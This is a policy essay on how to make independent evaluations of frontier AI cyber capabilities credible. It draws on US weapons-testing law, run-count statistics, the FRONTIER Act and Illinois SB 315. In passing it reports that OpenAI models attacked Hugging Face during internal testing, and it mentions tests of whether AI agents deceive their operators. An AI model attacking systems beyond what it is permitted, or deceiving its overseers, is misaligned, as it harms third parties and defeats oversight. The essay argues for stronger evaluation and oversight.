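Developers have a stake in the results, and they control more of the test than a program office does. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely dictate what an evaluation covers, who conducts it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Several of the group work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from stronger rules, but the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI support most of their description.

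Writing the test is not enough to make an evaluator independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs, such as computers, data, money and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators with authority over only the design never had more than partial independence. Governments can be in the same position. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model itself.

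The finding about the twelve projects follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Still, it is consistent with section 4171, which lets the Director both approve the test plan and decide how many missiles the Navy must buy for the test. An AI evaluator who writes excellent tasks but needs the developer's permission for every extra run has only the first of these powers.

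A weapons program, however, wants a strong test result, while an AI developer may want a weak one to speed a release or a strong one for marketing. Skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The best reply is that most of the Director's protections work whether the builder wants the findings understated or exaggerated. If Congress receives exactly what the tester wrote, nobody can change the report in either direction on the way.

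The rule on contractor involvement would need to change, though. Section 4171 keeps the contractor's staff out of the operational test because they might make a missile look better than it would in sailors' hands. An evaluator measuring how dangerous a model is has to find the most that a skilled attacker could get out of it, and the developer's engineers may know best how to do that. Excluding them could make the model look less dangerous than it is, which might benefit the developer. It would be better to let them suggest improvements to the testing while the evaluator decides what to try and when to stop.

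### What decision-makers learn

The evidence that builders distort what decision-makers learn is stronger for weapons than for AI. In 1983 government auditors compared summaries sent to Congress with the military testers' findings and identified what was missing. Nobody has done the same for AI cyber evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether "negative findings were softened or withheld", so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring. Kalkar and colleagues say political and ideological conflicts among evaluators need more research.

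Evaluations can be distorted even without bad intent. Developers have reportedly given evaluators very short deadlines, and Kalkar and colleagues say this makes it hard to reach a confident assessment.

An independent AI evaluation also has a different audience. The Director's report goes to the officials who decide whether to buy a weapon and to the committees that fund it. The developer's executives decide whether to release an AI model, and they already have their own staff's results. An independent evaluation mainly informs outsiders who can use an honest report but cannot hold back the model, such as a minister preparing for attacks or a hospital deciding how quickly to update its software.

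President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to share certain models with the US government before release, but it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A law that did no more than protect evaluators would therefore improve what people know about a model without giving anyone the power to act on that knowledge.

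### What legal independence adds

The record of weapons testing moderately supports this premise. Krings and Coyle judged weapons less favorably than the services did from the same tests, and GAO mostly sided with the Director in the disputes it examined, but there is no comparison with similar weapons that lacked an independent Director. The copied assessments of the 1980s and the cuts of 2025 also suggest that legal independence achieves much less without enough staff.

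The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises a newer doubt, arguing that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

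*Slaughter* weakens this precedent less than it weakens a plan for an AI commission, because the Director never had protection against dismissal. The identical-report rule and the power over test plans do not depend on that protection. *Loper Bright* could matter more. The Navy and the Director settle disagreements about the meaning of section 4171 inside the Pentagon, but an AI developer could sue over the meaning of an AI testing law, and a judge would then decide what Congress meant. Gaps like the weapons law's undefined "sufficient professional staff" would be riskier in a law that private companies had reason to fight.

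### Private companies and their secrets

The Pentagon buys the weapons it tests and owns many of the records about them. AI developers are private companies, and the government has no general right to see their training records or question their staff. Even when sharing is voluntary, it can raise legal concerns. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises that the order's early-access arrangements have implications for intellectual property and competition that need careful evaluation.

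This difference is smaller than it looks. Even the Director has no general right to records that the Lantern's maker keeps on its own computers. The government also buys AI, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that it write audit requirements into its purchasing, with especially strong ones for defense. These requirements would affect only developers that want to sell to the government.

Congress can also require access by law rather than rely on contracts alone. Charnock and colleagues point to laws and regulations that provide for on-site inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and meat plants. Examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The operator of a nuclear plant must give resident inspectors office space and much the same access as its regular employees. Banks and nuclear plants have secrets too, and they have operated with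 inspectors for decades.

These examples show that deep access is possible, but not that it works well. Federal examiners found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the examiners had not made the bank fix those weaknesses quickly enough. Bank and nuclear inspectors also have a good deal of leverage because banks and nuclear plants need the government's permission to operate, whereas American AI developers do not.

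Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators who work inside AI companies on the companies' terms may make those terms seem normal and may narrow the purpose of evaluation. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to begin now, with government bodies eventually hearing the most serious unresolved concerns. The two groups disagree mainly about whether voluntary access leads to stronger rules or replaces them, and the few embedded assessments since March 2026 cannot settle that question.

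To protect secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off site and requiring a waiting period before they work for a competitor. Testing whether a model can break into a network mostly requires access to the model, including a version without the usual refusals, and enough computing power, so developers can usually withhold the training recipe, which competitors would most like to steal, from cyber evaluators.

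Developers might still go to court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not demand a hotel's guest records without giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court has allowed looser rules for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but AI is not one of them. Congress could address this by letting developers challenge a demand before complying. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that a company may be entitled to compensation if the government discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. An evaluator could reduce that risk by publishing its conclusions and sending sensitive evidence only to officials who must protect it.

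The outcome of free speech claims is harder to predict. An evaluator who publishes findings does not force the developer to say anything. But a law that barred a company from releasing a model until a report arrived could face a challenge that the Pentagon has never had to answer over a missile program. The company could argue that the model is a form of speech and that the government may not block it in advance.

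### How many runs are enough

The rules on adequacy carry over more easily. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one suitable case. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

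Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can finish the network, but give only a rough idea of how often it would. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. GPT-5.5 later also finished the same network in three of ten attempts, which gives the skeptics some support, but with so few attempts one model could still be much better than the other.

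Even if all ten attempts to break the model had failed, it might still break in up to 26 percent of attempts. That limit comes from the calculation used for the Lantern, with failures in place of successes and the stricter 95 percent confidence level. Lowering the limit to 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row.

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate fails every run |
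|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

The figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model and the network stay the same. Even at a 5 percent success rate, an attacker who tried 20 such networks would have a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one.

If the developer sets the number of runs, it controls how much a failure can prove, and it can influence the result without falsifying anything or pressuring the evaluator. A company that wants its model to look weak can allow only ten runs and truthfully report that the model never broke in, even though a model that succeeds one time in four could also fail all ten. If the company wants a strong result instead, it can repeat the test until one run succeeds and then advertise that run.

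The evaluator should therefore choose the number of runs before the test starts and report all of them, much as the Director decides how many missiles a test needs. The size of each run also matters. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos was still improving at that limit. Fifty-nine runs of that size could use 5.9 billion tokens. The expense is significant, but a developer can reuse the same model for every run, whereas the Navy loses a $2 million missile with every shot.

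If the developer will not allow more than ten runs, the evaluator can still report that the test was too small to rule out a dangerous success rate. The Director's separate verdict on whether testing was adequate serves the same purpose. Even with more runs, the results could not show how the model would do against a well-defended company, because AISI's network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

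### Models that change within weeks

A test result can also go out of date. AISI soon received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because if the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still do at least that much better about 18 percent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change its estimates.

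The Pentagon's timetable would be too slow for evaluating AI. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Operational testing of the F-35 took almost five years, long enough for about twelve such doublings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

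The Pentagon has the same problem with its own AI. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, acknowledges that rapid changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests, and calls for ongoing evaluation. Congress's 2025 alternative pathway responds to similar concerns but removes the Director's power to insist on a particular test. An AI evaluator with continuous access could likewise be well informed about a model but unable to delay its release.

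AI has no fixed production gate because no law creates one. Software would allow one, since a developer still has to decide when to let customers use a model. A limited release also somewhat resembles low-rate production. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with 150 organisations before any wider release, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), and an evaluator could have reported before the next stage. The gate would have to come early, though. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a check before public release would have come too late. Early checks also matter because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies for repair.

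The June order requests 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let developers comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days may be enough for 59 runs if the evaluator can do many at once and has the test ready, but it leaves little time to build a new test or check a repair.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* compares frontier evaluation to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. It favors measurement at each step, by engineers who work with the development teams. Early measurement would find faults sooner, but those engineers might have to judge models they had helped to improve. Congress kept the Director out of developmental testing to avoid this conflict. AI evaluators could have one group work with developers throughout and a separate group judge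 the models.

### Who has the expertise

Developers know their models better than anyone else does, and they pay well to keep the staff who have that knowledge. This is a serious obstacle to an outside review of how a model works or why it misbehaves. It matters less for cyber evaluation, which depends heavily on knowing how to attack networks. Security companies and intelligence agencies employ people with that skill, and AISI has been testing models' cyber abilities since 2023.

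Outside evaluators may still fail to draw out a model's best performance. AISI says that its narrower tests understate what models can do, because it runs the models with simple software and limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI also constantly needs harder tests. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in the narrower set on every attempt. If an office received money for only one good set of tests, that set would soon be obsolete.

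A long-term research center, like the one that worked for the Director, is a partial answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting for AI. Both need steady funding, and the American government has been moving away from it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that recent cuts removed decades of in-house expertise on cyber threats and that the June order does not explain how agencies will staff the new tests.

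### A government that wants to use the model

A government tester may have its own reason to favor a model. The June order gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Defense Department that spies on foreign networks and protects American ones. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the NSA will run a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and its director will decide which models may enter the government's early review. The order's stated aim is to harden systems against external threats (Federal Register, 2026).

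But the government also wants to conduct offensive cyber operations. The NSA was using Mythos in such operations with help from about six Anthropic employees inside the agency, according to people familiar with the arrangement cited by the Financial Times and relayed in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations*. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the official is the agency's deputy director. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the administration is also preparing to enlist companies against foreign cybercriminals.

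An agency that plans to use a model has good reason to test it carefully, but it also has reason to keep the results secret, stay friendly with the developer, and say nothing about a software flaw it hopes to exploit. None of these reports shows that the NSA has distorted an evaluation. Still, the arrangement resembles the one Congress objected to in 1983, when the military services tested the weapons they wanted.

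Congress dealt with that conflict by leaving the testers in the services and putting a Director over them who had no part in buying weapons. An equivalent for AI would let the NSA run the classified tests for which it is best qualified. An official with no role in cyber operations would approve the test plans, see the raw results and send Congress a report that the NSA could not edit. That official would still work for the President, as the Director does, so the arrangement would protect the findings from interference by the NSA more than by the White House.

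CAISI is the obvious candidate for similar independence, but it is moving closer to the White House. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there to report to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings.

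Secrecy is also unfair to developers. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark that makes its model a "covered" one. He added that a company can decline the program but not the label. At the Pentagon, the Director must seek the military departments' comments on a draft of the annual report and publish those that arrive on time. A government evaluator could give a developer's security-cleared staff a similar chance to respond, without letting them change the verdict.

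### What a government evaluator and a third party could each use

The parts of the weapons law divide fairly clearly into those Congress could give a government evaluator and those a third party could get by contract.

| Part of the weapons law | Government evaluator | Third-party evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the size of the test | By law, if the developer must also provide the model | By contract |
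| Separate verdict on adequacy | By law | By contract, or simply by publishing one |
| Unedited report to Congress | By law | A contract could name an outside recipient |
| Access to records | By new law or as a condition of purchase | Whatever the developer grants, unless a law requires more |
| Delay until the report arrives | By new law, with a risk of court challenges | Only if a law or contract makes release depend on it |
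| Rules on conflicts of interest | By law, including separation from cyber operations | By the evaluator's own policy or by contract |
| Protection for staff and money | Weak, as the cuts of 2025 showed | Depends on donors, fees or a fund |

The identical-report rule is the easiest part of the precedent for a government evaluator to copy, and probably the most useful. It needs no new power over private companies and would address the main fear about CAISI, that someone will quietly soften its findings. Congress could require it now for the existing voluntary tests. A power to demand models or delay their release would do much more, but it would draw lawsuits and need a far larger staff than $10 million a year can pay for.

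The weapons-testing law does not show how to protect a government evaluator from the administration. The President can dismiss the Director, and the Secretary of Defense can take away most of the staff. Congress would have to add safeguards for an AI evaluator or accept that a hostile administration could weaken it.

A third-party evaluator is less vulnerable to pressure from a cabinet secretary than a government one. METR kept publishing after CAISI stopped, and no American official controls its budget. But a third party depends on the developer for access, and a contract protects it only until the contract ends. The most important terms are therefore those the parties settle before anyone sees a result: the number of runs, the version of the model, the grounds for redaction and the right to say that the test was inadequate. An evaluator can insist on these terms without any new law, provided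 it is willing to turn down the work.

An AI developer can replace a demanding evaluator with a less demanding one. The Lantern's program manager cannot do that, because the law names the official who must approve the test. To give third-party AI evaluators the same protection, a law would have to require an evaluation and prevent the developer from choosing the evaluator.

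## Laws and proposals that would protect AI evaluators

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor, but each developer may choose its auditor. Bills before Congress would go further on access and reporting, but none would give a government tester the Director's protections or clearly stop a company from replacing a demanding evaluator.

### Illinois and the European Union

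California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

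The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a brief by the software reseller Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These rules exclude auditors who own shares in the developer, but they don't protect an auditor from losing next year's contract after a harsh report.

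For cyber evaluation, the bigger gap is in what the auditor checks. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include writing and implementing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Suppose a developer's framework promises to test the model ten times on a simulated network before each release. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran all ten tests and that the model failed each time. But the audit need not report that the model might still succeed a quarter of the time.

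The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to operational testing, because outsiders have to test the model itself. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring developers who sign to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". But signing is voluntary, and a developer may try to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs also has to find its own evaluator, and is excused if it looks early and finds no qualified one. A company whose terms no serious evaluator would accept might therefore end up with no outside test.

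### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The table compares it with the weapons law, the Illinois law and H.R. 9363, Obernolte's narrower bill on the government's testing centre.

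| Component | Weapons law | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | President appoints with Senate consent and may remove | Developer hires the auditor | Developer hires a licensed verifier | Commerce Secretary appoints the centre's director |
| Report to the legislature | Identical copy of each report | None | Verifiers' reports go to officials, not to Congress | Yearly overview, without test reports |
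| Authority over adequacy | Director approves test plans | Auditor checks compliance | Commerce approves a verifier's methods when licensing it | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
| Gate on release | Full production waits for the report | None | No routine gate, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | None |
| Access | Defense Department records the Director considers necessary | Required by law | Records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work | Voluntary |
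| Money | Separate budget line for the office; program pays for the test | Developer pays | Developer pays; almost nothing for the new federal office | $20 million a year authorised |
| Conflict rules | Strict limits on contractors | No financial interest in the developer | Commerce must write them | None for evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the company's controls on catastrophic risk are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. Catastrophic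 risk would include a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The rules on access are much stronger than those in today's contracts. The developer must promptly provide unredacted records and let the verifier talk to its staff and examine its systems. It may impose security restrictions only if they are narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The verifier must describe any serious limit on access in its report. A developer that breaks the access rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The two sides could still argue over what is "reasonably necessary", a dispute that Section 139 avoids inside the Pentagon by letting the Director decide.

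The verifier must report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. This is close to the identical-report rule, because the developer cannot edit the report before an official sees it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thinks the developer has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can inspect the full text and rule on the redactions. No government official has that power over the redactions in METR's October report on Anthropic.

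Congress would get anonymised summaries of safety incidents, copies of any emergency orders, and a yearly GAO study of whether the verifiers are independent, but it would not automatically receive the verifiers' reports. If an Under Secretary ignored a damning report, the committees might see only the redacted version.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. The Director approves plans for particular tests, whereas the Under Secretary would approve a verifier's plan only once, before it had any clients. The bill does not specify how many attempts an evaluator needs or which version of the model the company must supply. It would, however, let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

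The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier that approves inadequate protections to please a client therefore risks its whole business. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

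A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. Unlike a missile program, an AI developer could release models without waiting for a report and carry on until the Secretary intervened. But the power to suspend internal use would at least cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

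### An office created in one line

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary alone would make the appointment, although all other under secretaries of Commerce need the Senate's consent. The bill gives the new office no special hiring powers and authorises no money for it beyond a registration fee that covers only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules. According to the critique, Congress will probably add to these provisions, since the bill is at an early stage.

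The long delay before the test office had its first Director suggests this weakness is serious. A similar delay could do more harm under the FRONTIER Act, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients. The duty would never begin if the Secretary made no appointment or the Under Secretary issued no license.

The bill would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those this would override. Federal compliance audits would replace the state ones, with higher penalties, and state attorneys general could choose to help enforce them. But Illinois legislators could no longer add a real test of cyber capability.

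### Putting the government centre into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) covers the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has had no law of its own so far. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and let it test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

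The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, at least until the law expired after five years, but it would do little to protect the independence of the centre's findings. The director would have no fixed term, and the Commerce Secretary would not have to explain a dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not be required to, so an order to stop publishing, like the one the centre reportedly received, would not violate the bill.

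The bill also forbids the centre to publish information from a developer without the developer's consent. This is reasonable for trade secrets and may encourage companies to volunteer. But a useful test report must identify the version of the model tested and the limits on the test, and a developer unhappy with the result could try to block publication by arguing that it had supplied those details. Congress could prevent this by stating that the centre's own results do not count as the developer's information.

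The bill would let the centre's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, much as the Pentagon's testing director has a right of access to the Secretary of Defense. This would stop a Commerce official from blocking the assessments. But critics already fear pressure from the White House, and the bill gives the centre's director no similar right to go to Congress.

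The $20 million a year would double the centre's current allocation if Congress provided it. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money.

### The June draft and Senator Cantwell's framework

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The 269-page draft combined a law for the centre with private verifiers and a three-year ban on state laws regulating AI model development. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to the LessWrong critique. Fathom, the group that devised the verifier model, says in an opinion piece that the centre would have worked with other agencies and outside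 experts to decide what risk was acceptable (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*).

The draft also had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. This omission would affect evaluators, because a verifier could demand to interview an engineer, but the Act would not protect the engineer from being fired for answering frankly.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published AI safety principles on 7 October. Under her plan, the government's standards institute would set safety standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the plan has no legislative text and leaves enforcement undecided. A committee aide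 suggested that national security experts should test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Hacking ability could fit either category, so a bill would need to specify who tests it.

### Who supports the bills and where they stand

OpenAI backs parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this is the first time the company has supported a federal requirement of that kind. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also favours the bill because it draws on private expertise and reserves Commerce Department intervention for emergencies.

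Much of the opposition concerns the ban on state laws. When the June draft appeared, Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its ban a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in return for displacing state laws. The ban in the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date, so it may not satisfy these critics.

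President Trump's resistance to regulation is a bigger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has said he is working on an AI bill, and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

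None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

The bills leave a conflict of interest in place, and several groups outside government have tried to solve it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined what would make them credible. If evaluators all insist on the same conditions, a developer will find it harder to get looser terms by switching evaluators. But the standard doesn't fund tests, and because it is voluntary, a developer still chooses its evaluators and could hire one that hasn't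 adopted it.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies and can punish bad work. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

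This would improve the quality of audits but keep the usual payment arrangement, in which public companies hire and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check that relies on the company's word from a deep investigation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do that for a frontier developer.

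The Federation of American Scientists goes furthest in separating the developer from its evaluator. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. A company would pay for audits without choosing the auditor, much as a weapons program pays for a test it does not control. Auditors would therefore not risk losing a client by writing a harsh report.

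But companies would choose whether to join and pay the fees, so a developer expecting a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse might also hesitate to assign its toughest auditors to a large contributor that threatened to leave. Congress could solve both problems by making the fees compulsory. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the cuts of 2025 showed how quickly an administration can weaken one. Its managers would need protection too, because pressure on them could affect every audit they assigned.

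### A statute modelled on the weapons law

The statute sketched below is an original adaptation of sections 139 and 4171 to AI cyber evaluation, with changes where those sections have proved weak. No member of Congress has proposed it, and its numbers are starting points for debate. The statute would apply only to the largest developers and would create a government office that could also hire outside evaluators.

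1. The President appoints a Director of AI Cyber Evaluation for five years, with the Senate's consent. Nobody who worked for a developer or in government cyber operations in the previous two years is eligible. The President must give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before dismissing the Director, and a career deputy runs the office during a vacancy. Section 139 sets no term or notice period, and the first Director's post stood empty for seventeen months. A President could still ignore the notice, as President Trump did with the inspectors general.

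2. No official who promotes the AI industry or runs cyber operations may supervise the Director. Anyone in government who wants a finding changed must ask in writing, and the committees receive the request along with the report. If the request comes by phone, the Director must make a note of it and send them that. This guards against pressure on a draft, which the identical-report rule does not prevent.

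3. The developer must supply the model, including a version without its usual refusals, and enough computing power to test it. It must also hand over any records the Director considers necessary within ten working days or pay a daily penalty. If it objects, a judge decides quickly. Section 139 sets no deadline and does not reach records that a contractor keeps on its own computers.

4. The Director decides how to test the model, how many attempts to make and how long each may last. The law sets a target for what the test must be able to detect. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success takes 59 independent attempts if the model succeeds 5 percent of the time, and 299 if it succeeds 1 percent of the time. A developer could not weaken the test by capping its use of the model, and Congress could tighten the target as the danger grew.

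5. An assessment that relies mainly on the developer's own tests does not count. This closes the gap left by the word "exclusively" in section 4171. "Mainly" is vaguer, so the Director would have to explain in each report how much of the evidence came from the developer.

6. The developer, the responsible Secretary and the committees of Congress receive the same report on the same day. The report gives one verdict on the model and another on whether the test was adequate. A public version must state the model version, the dates, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The 2022 rule on the Pentagon's annual report sets no such minimum. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft and add its comments in an appendix, but may not edit the findings.

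7. The developer may not release the model widely until the report arrives or 45 days have passed since it supplied everything the Director required. The Director may extend the period once, by 30 days, with published reasons. A shorter check applies before the developer runs a new model on any system that could reach the internet. The weapons law sets no deadline for the Director, which a private company could reasonably call unfair.

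8. A report lapses when the developer substantially changes the model. The President may exempt a particular model after notifying Congress but may not exempt a whole category. The middle tier and the alternative pathway of 2025 show how easily a category can grow until it covers the programs that most need testing.

9. Developers pay a fee, set by a formula based on their spending on AI, into a fund that only the Director may use. The law also sets a minimum number of staff, which only Congress can lower. The duty to provide "sufficient" staff did not stop the Pentagon's layoffs. The agency that examines national banks already lives mostly on fees from the banks, so the idea is not new. A fixed formula keeps a developer from bargaining over its fee after a bad report.

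10. The Director chooses any outside evaluators from an accredited list and pays them from the fund. They may not own shares in a developer. The developer's engineers may suggest ways to get more out of the model, but they have no part in scoring the results. The Director must publish any waiver of the conflict rules before the work begins, since the Inspector General's review of a Pentagon waiver can come after the adviser has started.

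11. A developer may not punish an employee for helping an evaluator, or cut off an outside evaluator because of a finding. A contract that would conceal the existence of a test has no effect. The weapons law has no need of the rule on access, because a program office cannot dismiss the Director.

The seventh clause would attract the most opposition and the strongest challenge in court, so the statute should state that the other clauses remain in force if a judge strikes it down. An administration that wanted a model on sale quickly could also exploit the automatic release date by leaving the office understaffed and waiting 45 days. The fund and the staffing minimum make this harder, but a President could still appoint a Director who was willing to let the deadline pass.

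Congress might decide that delaying every major release would do too much harm, especially when a new model could help defenders repair their software. It could then replace the seventh clause with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Releases would go ahead by default, but when deciding whether to leave a dangerous model on the market, the Secretary would know that the committees had read the same report.
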